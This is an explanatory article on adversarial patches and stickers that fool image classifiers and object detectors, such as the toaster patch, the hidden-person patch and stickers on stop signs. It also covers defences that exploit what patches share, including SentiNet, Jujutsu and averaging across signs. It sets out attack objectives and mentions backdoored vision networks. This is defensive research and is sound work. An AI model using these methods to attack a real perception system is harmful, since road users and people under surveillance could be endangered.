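# Detecting adversarial patches and stickers by what they have in common

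## Adversarial patches and stickers, and why attackers reuse them

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one part of a scene, that an attacker has optimised to make an image-recognition model give a wrong output. The attacker usually prints the pattern and puts it where a camera will record it. In a sticker attack, the attacker puts one or more small stickers, printed or plain, on an object such as a traffic sign. Known examples include a sticker that makes a classifier label a banana as a toaster, and a square of cardboard that hides the person holding it from a person detector.

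Attackers tend to make one pattern and reuse it in many scenes, and patches made by similar methods tend to resemble one another. A defender can therefore search for what the patches have in common. This uniformity may be in the pattern itself or in something less visible, such as the pattern's effect on the model. How much of the uniformity an attacker can avoid depends on how patches work and how attackers make them.

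### What the models output

An image classifier assigns a probability to each of its classes. The class with the highest probability is its single prediction for the whole image, even if the image contains several objects.

An object detector returns a list of boxes. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time. YOLOv2 divides the image into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and makes five predictions in each cell. Each prediction consists of a box's position, width and height, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a score for each class. A picture of 416 by 416 pixels yields 13 × 13 cells and 845 candidate boxes. To hide a person from the detector, the attacker has to lower the score of every box that would otherwise report that person.

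### From faint noise to a patch

In the first adversarial examples, the attacker added noise to every pixel, too faint for a person to notice but enough to change the model's answer. A single noise pattern can also work on many images. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) deals with patterns that each change a classifier's answer on at least 80% of natural images and have about 4% of the average image's magnitude.

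Outside a computer this is close to useless. The attacker would have to tint everything in view, background included, and the camera would hardly record the tint. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, give this as the reason why physical attackers turned to patches, which alter a small area and alter it as strongly as they like. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, wrote the operation as

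x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image, x' the attacked image and δ the patch pattern. The mask m is the same size as the image, with a 1 wherever the patch lies and a 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Pixels outside the patch stay unchanged. Unlike ordinary noise, the patch replaces the pixels it covers, so a patch value of 0.9 gives a brightness of 0.9 even if the original was 0.3. The patches of Karmon and colleagues measured 42 by 42 pixels in images of 299 by 299, about 2% of the area, and did not cover the main object.

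A patch is universal, meaning it works on many different images, only if the attacker optimises it for that. When Karmon and colleagues optimised a patch for one image and one position, shifting it by a single pixel restored the correct answer. They then used a random image from a set of 100 and a random position at each optimisation step. On 100 new images, the resulting patches that were restricted to ordinary pixel values made the attacker's chosen class the top answer in 74.1% of attempts.

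### The universal objective

The standard statement of that goal comes from Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. With δ for the patch, it reads

δ̂ = arg max over δ of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(δ, x, l, t)) ], with x ∼ X, l ∼ L, t ∼ T

Here ŷ is the target class, such as toaster, and Pr is the probability that the classifier assigns to it. The operator A transforms the patch by t, such as a rotation or a change of size, and pastes it into image x at location l. This is the mask formula, where l and t determine the area the mask covers. X is a set of training images, L is a distribution over locations, and T is a distribution over transformations. E is the average over images, locations and transformations, and δ̂ is the patch that maximizes this average.

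The logarithm gives difficult scenes more weight. A scene where the target class gets a probability of 0.9 adds a penalty of about 0.1, while one where it gets 0.01 adds about 4.6. In practice the attacker samples some images, locations and transformations, computes how each patch pixel should change to raise the average log-probability, takes a small step and repeats, leaving the network unchanged.

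Averaging over transformations predates the adversarial patch. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced it as Expectation Over Transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), because ordinary adversarial examples stopped working when the viewpoint or lighting changed. They simulated those changes during optimisation, so that only patterns that kept fooling the classifier scored well. Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in 2.

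Athalye and colleagues found that making an attack robust to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. Universal patches show the same tendency. Karmon and colleagues report that Brown's patches had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of tested conditions, even with full access to the model.

### The toaster and the hidden person

Brown and colleagues trained one patch jointly against five classifiers that had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of the five, VGG16, labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the team printed the patch as a sticker and placed it beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, was far less effective than the patch. The sticker also had some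 effect on a phone app that the team had not trained it against, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

It is less clear why adversarial patches work. Brown's team suggested that a classifier must give one answer, so it picks the most salient item, and that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by computing which pixels would have to change to restore the right answer. Many were outside the patch, and in some images almost none were inside it. This is a problem for any defence that looks for patches with a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of an image influences the model's output.

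The patch by Thys and colleagues was a hiding attack: it stops a detector from reporting an object, here a person. People vary far more than stop signs do, in clothes, pose and size, so the team optimised over many photographs of pedestrians. They pasted the current patch onto each person, rotated it by up to 20 degrees, rescaled it, added noise and changed its brightness and contrast. They then adjusted its pixels to reduce

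total loss = α × non-printability + β × total variation + objectness

The non-printability term adds up each patch pixel's distance to the nearest printable colour. The total variation term adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, √((p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²), so smooth patches score lower than noisy ones. The objectness term is the highest objectness score left in the image, and lowering it hides objects from the detector. The weights α and β came from trial and error.

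At a fixed alarm threshold, YOLOv2 still detected 87.14% of people who had a square of random noise pasted on them, but only 26.46% of those with the best patch. The baseline without a patch is 100% because the detector's own output on clean images served as the ground truth, so the figures measure alarms lost relative to that baseline. A printed version about 40 cm square also generally worked on camera if the person held it in the right place. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, which has a different design.

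### Why one pattern serves many scenes

Attackers reuse patches partly because they print them. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot adapt a printed patch to the next scene. Projected light is easier to change, but it requires a projector at the scene.

A more important reason to reuse a patch is that someone who wears one, or leaves one on a table, does not know what else will be in the picture or where the camera will be. Brown and colleagues presented the main advantage of their method as letting an attacker work without knowing the image under attack, and put the finished pattern on the internet for others to print.

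Changes of angle and light force an attacker to make one pattern that works in many photographs, but these can all be photographs of the same thing, as with the turtle, so they give only a limited reason to reuse the pattern elsewhere. Thys and colleagues noted that an attacker could use footage of the target location to make a patch for that location, and presumed that it would work better there than a general one. Such a patch is input-specific, meaning that it is optimised for one image or scene and doesn't need to work on others. Attackers therefore reuse patches because it is convenient and their knowledge is limited, and one with enough time and information could stop doing so. Even then, a camera that films the scene for a minute records the same printed patch in every frame.

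### Four things that attacked inputs may share

The most obvious feature that reused stickers share is their pattern. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, digitally placed identical black or white rectangles at the same position on pictures of a stop, a yield and a merge sign, and a sign classifier misread all three with few exceptions. A defender who finds the same rectangle in the same place on several signs has reason to suspect an attack before running any model.

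Adversarial inputs may also share an effect on the classifier. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) cuts a suspicious region out of an image, pastes it onto clean images and counts how many change to the same class. A universal patch changes the class of most of them because its maker optimised it to do so, whereas a small piece of an ordinary object rarely does.

Different attacks can also produce similar responses inside the network. *PatchGuard* (2020) concerns networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image. A patch can corrupt only a few features in such a network, so it must drive them to abnormally high values to change the answer, which leaves a small cluster of extreme activity.

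Finally, optimised patches tend to be visually busier than walls, roads or clothing. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes Jedi, a defence that looks for regions of high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict.

An attack can have one of these kinds of uniformity without the others. A plain black rectangle has zero entropy inside it, so an entropy test finds nothing in its interior, but its repetition from sign to sign is obvious. Two toaster patches that started from different random pixels may look different and still make a classifier label the same photographs as toasters. Karmon's single-image patches fail when pasted onto other images, so a test on other images would miss them, but their texture might still reveal them. A naturalistic patch, which has to look like an ordinary picture such as a dog or a flower, may lose the unusual texture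 and keep its effect. The objection that attackers can vary their patches to avoid detection is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of uniformity the variation removes and how much that weakens the attack.

### How researchers score attacks and defences

Suppose a detection method checks 1,000 images, of which 100 contain a patch. It flags 90 of the 100 patched images and 45 of the 900 clean ones, so its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%. Even a small false positive rate can be a burden where patches are rare. Chou and colleagues report an average true positive rate of 96.22% and a true negative rate of 95.36%, which means false alarms on 4.64% of clean images. If those rates held for a camera where one image in 10,000 contained a patch, a million images would produce about 96 correct alarms and 46,000 false ones.

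*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) defines attack success rate as the share of objects the model got right before the attack that it gets wrong under attack. If a detector finds 80 people without patches and only 20 of them with patches, the rate is 1 − 20/80, or 75%.

Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), measures how well a predicted region fits the true one. It is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. If the predicted square for a 40 by 40 pixel patch is the right size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the two squares share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6.

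Average precision (AP) scores an object detector from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. AP averages precision as recall rises. Suppose the test images contain four people, and the detector's boxes, from most to least confident, are correct, correct, wrong, correct. Precision is 1 at the first person found, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses the fourth person, who contributes 0. AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 × 100, or about 69. If a hiding attack leaves only the first box, AP falls to 25. AP@0.5 means that a box counts as correct when its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

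On this measure, patches remain a serious problem for undefended detectors. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran hiding attacks against 11 detectors, using patches made for each one, and found a mean person AP@0.5 of 30.74, ranging from 4.56 for the weakest detector to 65.14 for the strongest. They also warn against judging a defence by how accurately it locates patches. NAPGuard, a trained patch detector, located them best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. NAPGuard and NutNet had similar mean person AP, at 75.94 and 76.53, so the size of the difference between them depends on the measure used.

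## Recognising the same sticker on several signs or dates

Traffic signs are a good place to look for a repeated sticker, because every stop sign in a country has the same design and the defender knows what a clean one looks like. Wei and colleagues add that a sign usually has a single plain pattern, so any added mark is very noticeable. However, drivers pass dirty and vandalised signs every day, and the best-known sticker attack on signs relied on drivers ignoring such marks.

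### Graffiti on a stop sign

In that attack, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and made a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit. They had full access to the classifier and looked for the change δ that minimised

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(x + T(M·δ)), y*) ]

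M is a mask that confines the change to the sticker areas, and the first term, weighted by λ, keeps the change small. NPS is a non-printability score of the same kind that Thys and colleagues used later. J measures how far the output of the classifier f is from the target label y*. E averages J over photographs x of the sign taken at different distances, at different angles and in different light, and T moves the stickers with the sign as the view changes.

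The team found positions for the stickers by first optimising over the whole face of the sign, with a penalty that concentrated the change in a few small areas. They then put the mask over those areas, shaped it like graffiti and optimised again.

Their main target was LISA-CNN, a small network for American signs. The stickers produced the 45 mph label from all 15 stationary combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of the frames the team sampled while driving towards the sign. Stickers in the shape of the words LOVE and HATE produced the target label from 10 of the 15 positions. The team made another set of stickers for a classifier of mostly German signs, and these worked from 12 of 15 positions and in 87.5% of frames. But the team had cropped every image by hand to match the clean ones. With looser automatic crops, the target label came up only 70% of the time on the first classifier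 and 60% on the second.

RP2 gives a defender little repetition to look for across signs, because the attacker computed the stickers for one type of sign and one classifier. Attacking a yield sign would require another set.

Newer tests suggest that RP2 is a weak threat to cars on sale. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) adapted RP2 and two later methods to hide signs from detection. They optimised the stickers on academic detectors, then drove four recent car models towards the signs. RP2 hid the sign in one of its ten combinations of car, sign and academic detector, where it worked on all three runs. Across the three methods, the attacks succeeded in 2 of 30 combinations.

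### One rectangle on three signs

Etim and Szefer wanted a sticker that would work in the same position on any sign. In earlier work such as *Adversarial Sticker* (2021), the attacker had to find a position for each sign. Etim and Szefer outlined each sign, kept the area that all the outlines share, and moved plain rectangles with no optimised texture around inside it. The rectangles' widths and heights ranged from 5% to 50% of the sign's, in 5-point steps. They pasted the rectangle on all the signs at each position and kept the position where LISA-CNN's average confidence in its wrong answers was highest. They needed the classifier's outputs but not its weights.

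Before the attack, LISA-CNN correctly classified the signs in three Street View photographs with 77% to 89% confidence. Etim and Szefer tried attacks with one and two rectangles, in every combination of black and white. The table shows the classifier's percentage confidence in its wrong answer at the best size and position for each combination.

| Stickers | Stop | Yield | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
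| One black | 86.85 | 65.44 | 88.42 |
| One white | 37.79 | read correctly | 90.49 |
| Black and black | 60.67 | 55.24 | 75.27 |
| Black and white | 49.17 | 23.70 | 95.41 |
| White and black | 67.25 | 58.87 | 87.05 |
| White and white | 25.98 | read correctly | 91.50 |

That makes 16 misreadings out of 18. The classifier answered "pedestrian crossing" in 15 of them, and Etim and Szefer, who treated the network as a black box, do not know why. They worry that a car merging onto a highway could brake for a crossing that isn't there. The pattern is useful to a defender because a series of different signs all read as pedestrian crossings is suspicious in itself.

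Three photographs are weak evidence for the word "universal". Etim and Szefer counted successes on the same pictures they had used to choose the position, and they tried no other signs, no second classifier and no printed sticker. The rectangles are also big. The best black one measured 40% by 50% of the sign, or a fifth of a square sign's area. Confidence in the wrong label generally grew with the size of the black rectangle, as expected if it worked by hiding the sign. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that defenders face the same difficulty, because a small symbol at the centre decides what a sign means and a mask big enough to cover a patch can hide the symbol entirely.

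Etim and Szefer warn that filtering the input, or training the network on attacked examples, may fail against a universal sticker. They call for more robust defences but do not test any. Their attack assumes a car that relies on its camera alone, with no map to check a sign against. They do not discuss looking for the repeated rectangle, although *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), on adversarial posters laid on the road, argues that a single fixed pattern is easier to defend against than a large set of different ones.

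### What a defender gains from repetition

Suppose a defender has photographs of N signs that all carry the same sticker in the same place. The defender aligns them and subtracts from each the clean template for its type, so that a stop sign and a yield sign both become nearly blank. At a pixel under the sticker, what remains of photograph i is

dᵢ = s + nᵢ

Here s is the sticker's contrast with the clean sign, assumed for simplicity to be the same on every sign, and nᵢ is all other variation, from light, dirt, fading, camera noise and poor alignment. Let s be 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and let nᵢ have a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 0.4. On one sign, the variation hides the sticker. Averaging N photographs leaves s unchanged but reduces the standard deviation of the other variation to σ/√N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is s√N/σ.

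| Signs | Remaining variation | Signal-to-noise ratio | Clean pixels marked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 25 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.6% |

The last column assumes that the variation is normally distributed and that the defender marks every pixel whose average exceeds 0.1, which is half the sticker's contrast. All the numbers are illustrative and don't come from published results.

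They also assume that the variation on one sign is independent of the variation on another. If every pair of signs has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N), which never falls below ρσ². Even with ρ at 0.1, the ratio for 100 signs is 1.5 instead of 5, and adding more signs can't raise it above 1.6. A constant exposure error in the camera or a template in the wrong shade of red could cause such a correlation. Consecutive video frames of one sign are worse, because the dirt also stays in place and averaging brings it out as clearly as the sticker.

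An attacker may also put stickers on only some of the signs. If only 10 of the 100 signs have one, the average contrast drops to 0.02 and the ratio returns to about 0.5. A defender who does not know which signs to suspect would probably do better to compare them in small groups. The technique would be most useful for faint marks and poor pictures, since a large black rectangle is obvious in a single photograph. *REAP* (2023), a benchmark with more than 14,000 real traffic signs and the geometry and lighting needed to paste patches on them realistically, would be a reasonable place to try it.

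### Comparing dates, frames and vehicles

No published detector appears to match a sticker from sign to sign in this way. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (Etim and Szefer, 2024) comes closest on dates, comparing a sign with older pictures of the same sign. Etim and Szefer published the universal sticker a few months later. In their defence, the car uses its location to fetch three past Street View photographs, runs the classifier on them and its current view, and takes a majority vote. They tested this on five signs with digitally added shadows, all of which LISA-CNN misclassified. The vote classified all five correctly, while a network trained on shadowed examples got two right.

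The perfect score follows almost directly from the voting rule. Three old photographs outvote one new one whenever the classifier reads the old ones correctly, which it did all 15 times. The vote would therefore have defeated any attack, including a sticker, that changed only the current view. It might fail against a sticker that had been in place for several Street View visits. It also returns the old speed limit if the authorities have since changed it. Etim and Szefer suggest a warning when past and present readings disagree, and another when a new sign has too little history.

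Etim and Szefer's method only compares labels, using old photographs as votes, and does not look for the sticker. They did not try subtracting an old photograph from the current view, which would show where the sticker is. The old photograph would be a better template than the official design because it shows that particular sign, with its own dents and fading.

Within a single drive, a car can compare new frames with its own recent ones. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) compares a detector's output with its output half a second earlier. When a hiding patch comes into view, many detections vanish together, and the mean squared difference between the two outputs averages 46.9, compared with 25.5 for clean frames. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system finds the pixels that contributed most to it and paints over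 them.

Mu tested this on dashcam videos with digitally added patches. The system flagged 95% of the frames that contained a large patch, and 83% of its alarms were correct. The defence raised AP under attack, averaged over object classes, from 22 to 36, compared with 46 for the undefended detector on clean video. The system flagged only 52% of frames with smaller patches. This could be a problem when a car approaches a patch from a distance, because the patch looks small at first. If the system misses the patch at that point, it stores the corrupted output as a clean reference for later frames.

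*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2022) comes closer to following one patch through a video. The system uses features near the network's input to find a suspicious region in a key frame, then predicts the region's position in later frames from optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves. It does this to avoid repeating a computationally heavy search on every frame, not to gather more evidence that the region is a patch.

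Some cars on the road already have a cruder kind of memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each of their four cars for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still registered the sign. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, since one second of correct detection is enough to undo it. The memory helps an attacker who wants to make a false sign appear, because one mistaken detection may be enough.

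Sharing data between vehicles for this purpose has hardly gone beyond proposals. *bAdvertisement* (2022) proposes a database where drivers share the locations and contents of signs. This would reveal that a sign had been misread, but not necessarily why. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) checks whether the maps of occupied road space that cars build with laser scanners are consistent with each other. These checks can catch a car that sends false data, but a sticker would not alter such a map. A fleet that pooled its pictures of signs would have the many photographs that averaging requires.

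### Fallen leaves

A black rectangle on a stop sign is obviously deliberate. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) used a leaf instead, because a leaf could have come from a nearby tree. Even a person who finds the leaf and knows that it misled a car has no proof that anyone put it there. Much the same is true of snow, the subject of *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025).

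Etim and Szefer digitally placed pictures of a maple, an oak and a poplar leaf on photographs of five signs. For each leaf and sign, they searched over a grid of positions, eight angles and sizes from 10% to 50% of the sign's area, and kept the version that made LISA-CNN most confident in a wrong answer. Ten of the 15 pairs produced a wrong answer. All three leaves made LISA-CNN misclassify the merge sign as a pedestrian crossing with about 97% confidence, and all three also caused errors on the pedestrian crossing and turn-right signs. Only the maple leaf caused an error on the stop sign, at 59% confidence, and none did on the yield sign. They didn't test real leaves, and keeping one at the right spot and angle on a metal sign would be harder than pasting a picture. A leaf that covers half a sign would also look odd.

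Averaging across signs would do little to reveal an attacker's leaves, because the attacker chooses a new position, size and angle for each sign. Subtracting the template from a single sign would still reveal the leaf, but it would also reveal every leaf that landed there by chance. This is less of a problem for a car than for an investigator, because a chance leaf in an unlucky place can cause the same misreading, so the car needs to detect both.

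Etim and Szefer suggest that edges might reveal such attacks, though they did not build a detector. They ran the Canny algorithm, which marks places where brightness changes sharply, on each sign with and without its leaf. They then measured the total length of the edges, their average direction, and the average brightness (which they call intensity) and average position of the edge pixels. Intensity seemed the most promising to them. It changed by 7.49% on average in the ten successful attacks and by 3.69% in the five failures.

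The successes and failures overlap a lot despite the gap between these averages. A cut-off at 4% would catch seven of the ten successes and also two of the five failures. The oak leaf that fooled the classifier on the turn-right sign changed the intensity by only 0.11%, while the maple leaf that failed on the yield sign changed it by 7.19%. All five failures were on the yield and stop signs, so the gap may have more to do with those two signs than with the leaves.

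A detector would have to distinguish a sign with a leaf from a clean one, whether or not the leaf fools the classifier. Edge length looks more useful for that, since it increased in all 15 pictures, by 14% to 71%. But Etim and Szefer compared each picture with an identical photograph without the leaf, and a car will never have that photograph. They did not measure how much edge length differs between two ordinary photographs of the same sign, and nobody can set a threshold without that figure.

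The detector in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) needs no clean copy. It counts the shapes that a general-purpose segmentation model finds in a picture of a sign and raises an alarm when the count exceeds a fixed threshold, which the researchers chose from photographs of clean and attacked signs. It relies on their own attack adding many shapes and edges, but a single leaf or black rectangle might add only one or two.

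## Testing whether a suspicious region takes over other images

The transplant test measures how a suspicious region affects the classifier when the defender pastes it onto clean images. Unlike a count of shapes, it does not depend on what the region looks like. A universal patch has to work in almost any scene, including those the defender chooses.

This test needs only one picture of the patch, whereas averaging across signs needs many pictures. SentiNet, the system Chou and colleagues built around the test, needs access to the classifier's internals and a set of clean images, but no examples of attacks.

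### Finding the region to cut out

Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a cat next to a patch as "toaster". SentiNet first identifies other classes the picture might contain. It uses an algorithm called selective search to divide the picture into regions along its edges and patterns, then runs the classifier on each region separately and keeps the two classes with the highest confidence other than "toaster". Chou and colleagues chose two because ImageNet photographs contain about 1.5 classes on average.

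SentiNet then looks for the part of the picture responsible for each answer, using a saliency method called Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM works on the network's final pooling layer, which holds a stack of feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid of numbers that record how strongly the network responds to one kind of feature at each position. For a class c, Grad-CAM computes

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

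L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Here y is the network's score for class c before it converts scores into probabilities. Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. The weight αₖ is therefore the average amount the score would rise if feature map k became slightly more active. L is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative totals set to zero so that it keeps only evidence in favour of the class.

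For example, if two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a position where their values are 4 and 0 gets 0.5 × 4 = 2. A position with values of 1 and 2 gets 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and one with values of 0 and 5 gets −1, which becomes 0. SentiNet keeps every position that reaches 15% of the highest value on the map. If the highest value is 2, the cut-off is 0.3, so SentiNet keeps only the first of these three positions.

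The resulting mask often includes more than the patch. In a test on a face recognition network, it covered both the attacker's pattern and the face behind it. SentiNet therefore makes a mask for each of the two other classes and subtracts each one from the original mask, which should remove the face and leave the pattern. It then tests the original mask and the reduced ones.

### Separating a takeover from mere covering

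SentiNet pastes the region onto 100 clean images and counts how many the classifier now puts in the suspicious class. This works best for small regions, because a large one can cause errors just by hiding what was there.

To allow for this, SentiNet runs the test again with an inert pattern, usually random noise, in place of the region's contents. It records how confident the classifier is, on average, about these images. Suppose a toaster patch turns 95 of the 100 images into toasters, and noise of the same size leaves the average confidence at 0.8. The patch must owe its effect to its contents. If a photograph of a large dog changes 70 images but the same area of noise lowers the confidence to 0.2, covering explains much of the change. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

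Each region thus gets two numbers, and attacks cluster where both are high. SentiNet sets the boundary using only clean images. It divides one axis into intervals, finds the highest clean point in each, and fits a curve through these points. It then adds a margin based on how far clean points stray beyond the curve, and counts anything past that margin as an attack. A boundary fitted to known attacks might be tighter, but it could miss new kinds of attack.

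SentiNet's control with noise probably makes it miss plain stickers. If Etim and Szefer's black rectangles mislead a sign classifier by hiding the sign, noise of the same size should have much the same effect, and SentiNet would treat the rectangle as an ordinary large object.

### What SentiNet's average rates cover

Chou and colleagues report averages of 96.22% of attacks detected and 95.36% of clean images passed, across a mixture of attacks. The table shows the results for each attack, with false alarms given as a share of clean images.

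| Attack | Classifier's task | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan trigger, noise as the inert pattern | Faces | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Trojan trigger, checkerboard as the inert pattern | Faces | 99.2% | 0.5% |
| Backdoor | Road signs | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| One adversarial patch | ImageNet | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Two adversarial patches | ImageNet | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| Printed adversarial patch | ImageNet | 93.7% | 9.8% |

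The averages match the means of the first five rows and leave out the printed patch. Three of those five rows concern networks that an attacker had tampered with. In a trojan attack, the attacker changes the network's weights so that it responds to a chosen trigger. This attack counts twice in the averages, once for each inert pattern. In the backdoor attack, the attacker added altered pictures to the training data so that the network classified a stop sign with a yellow flower on it as a warning sign.

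For patches on an untouched network, SentiNet's digital results are slightly better than the average on detection and about the same on false alarms. Chou and colleagues pasted Brown and colleagues' toaster patch at random positions on 400 images, covering about a quarter of each. The patch fooled the classifier on 338 images, and SentiNet caught 333 of them.

The physical test of SentiNet used two videos of a banana, one with a printed patch beside it and one without. The undefended classifier was wrong on all 541 frames with the patch and right on all 610 without it. SentiNet missed about one patched frame in 16 and raised a false alarm on about one clean frame in ten. With a majority vote over every ten frames, it made no errors on either video. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one banana and one patch.

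SentiNet's speed is a problem for use in cars. Chou and colleagues estimate that an efficient implementation would take about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly for selective search. A car at 50 km/h covers about 35 metres in that time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, rebuilt SentiNet and measured 7.73 seconds on their machine. Their version reproduced the accuracy, detecting 98.11% of patches and raising false alarms on about 4% of clean images.

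### One patched frame in 10,000

With one patched frame in 10,000, as in the earlier example, SentiNet's average rates lead to about 464 false alarms and, most likely, one true one. The chance that any given alarm is genuine is

P(patch | alarm) = (0.9622 × 0.0001) / (0.9622 × 0.0001 + 0.0464 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.2%

Catching more patches would hardly change this, because even a perfect detection rate would leave the 464 false alarms, or about 980 at the banana video's false alarm rate. For half of all alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. To be 95% confident that a system achieves this, a defender would have to test about 30,000 clean images without a single false alarm. Researchers usually test far fewer. Chou and colleagues, for example, used 400 in their digital patch test.

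Taking a majority vote across video frames may reduce false alarms, but errors in successive frames aren't independent. Whatever made one frame suspicious, such as a very typical banana, is still there in the next. If the errors were independent, voting over ten clean frames would raise a false alarm in only about one group in 560,000. The real gain must be smaller and could be zero, and measuring it would take many videos of different scenes.

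How much a false alarm matters also depends on what follows it. Perhaps 464 false alarms are tolerable if each one makes a guard look at a screen for two seconds, but not if each one makes a car brake.

### Jujutsu

Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) designed *Jujutsu* to reduce false alarms while keeping the transplant test. They also wanted the classifier to recover the right answer after an attack, which SentiNet's tests do not include.

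Jujutsu finds the region with a saliency map that works directly on pixels. The basic map is M(x) = ∂F(x)/∂x, where F(x) is the network's output for the class it chose. A pixel scores highly if a tiny change to it would change that output a lot. Such maps are noisy, so Jujutsu averages them over n copies of the image with different random noise added:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ M(x + εᵢ), with εᵢ ∼ N(0, σ²)

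Jujutsu then replaces each value on the map with the average over the 51 by 51 pixel square around it. A patch's high values lie close together, so a single high value on a dog's nose can no longer outscore it. On patches covering 10% of the image, averaging raised detection from 91.93% to 98.35%. Jujutsu then draws a square covering about 20% of the picture around the highest point on the averaged map.

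Jujutsu pastes the contents of the box onto two clean images drawn at random from a set of 1,000. It puts them where each clean image's saliency map is lowest, which is usually background, so they seldom hide the main object. If the classifier gives both images the same label as the suspicious image, Jujutsu raises an alarm. Pasting at a random position instead increased the false alarm rate from 1.55% to 2.9%.

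Testing the region on more clean images reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. With one clean image, Jujutsu detected 98.79% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4.78% of unattacked pictures. With two, it detected 97.58% and raised false alarms on 1.76%, and with three, 96.40% and 0.82%. If the results on each clean image were independent, using two would have cut false alarms to about 0.2%. The actual drop was smaller because an object that takes over one picture is likely to take over another.

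After an alarm, Jujutsu erases some or all of the pixels in the box and fills the gap using a generative adversarial network, a model that can generate plausible content for the missing part. The classifier then labels the repaired image. If the label has not changed, Jujutsu withdraws the alarm, since removing a real patch should have changed it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a false alarm caused by a real Chihuahua, which made the classifier label a photograph of a wading bird "Chihuahua" when pasted into it. With up to half of the box erased, the classifier still labeled the repaired picture "Chihuahua", so Jujutsu withdrew the alarm. With three quarters erased, the dog was too damaged for the label to survive, and the false alarm stood.

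The tests used four collections of images: ImageNet; ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet; CelebA, a set of celebrity faces; and Place365, a set of scenes such as patios and restaurants. The square patches covered 5%, 6% or 7% of the picture. The table gives averages over the three sizes, with the whole box erased in the repair.

| Images | Attacks detected | False alarms before repair | False alarms after repair | Attacked images labelled correctly after repair |
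|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.89% | 4.02% | 1.74% | 77.47% |
| ImageNette | 99.70% | 8.76% | 0.91% | 95.51% |
| CelebA | 87.79% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 64.56% |
| Place365 | 99.06% | 0.52% | 0.20% | 81.39% |

Averaged over the four collections, Jujutsu detected 95.86% of attacks and raised false alarms on 0.71% of clean images. If one frame in 10,000 is patched, that is about 71 false alarms for each patched frame. In each false alarm, the repair has also changed the classifier's answer on a clean image, because Jujutsu drops any alarm where the answer stays the same. Detection was weakest for the smallest patch on faces, where the first stage found only 69.09% of attacks.

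For a physical test, Chen and colleagues printed the toaster patch, put it next to a mobile phone and filmed about 430 frames with the patch and as many without it. The patch fooled the classifier in 80% of the frames that contained it. The printed patch took up more of the picture than the digital patches had, so they enlarged the box. With half of the box erased, Jujutsu detected 95.91% of the attacks, raised false alarms on 2.99% of clean frames and recovered the right label in 95.32% of attacked frames. Erasing the whole box did not detect more attacks, and it lowered the recovery rate to 81.87% because the network had to fill in more of the picture.

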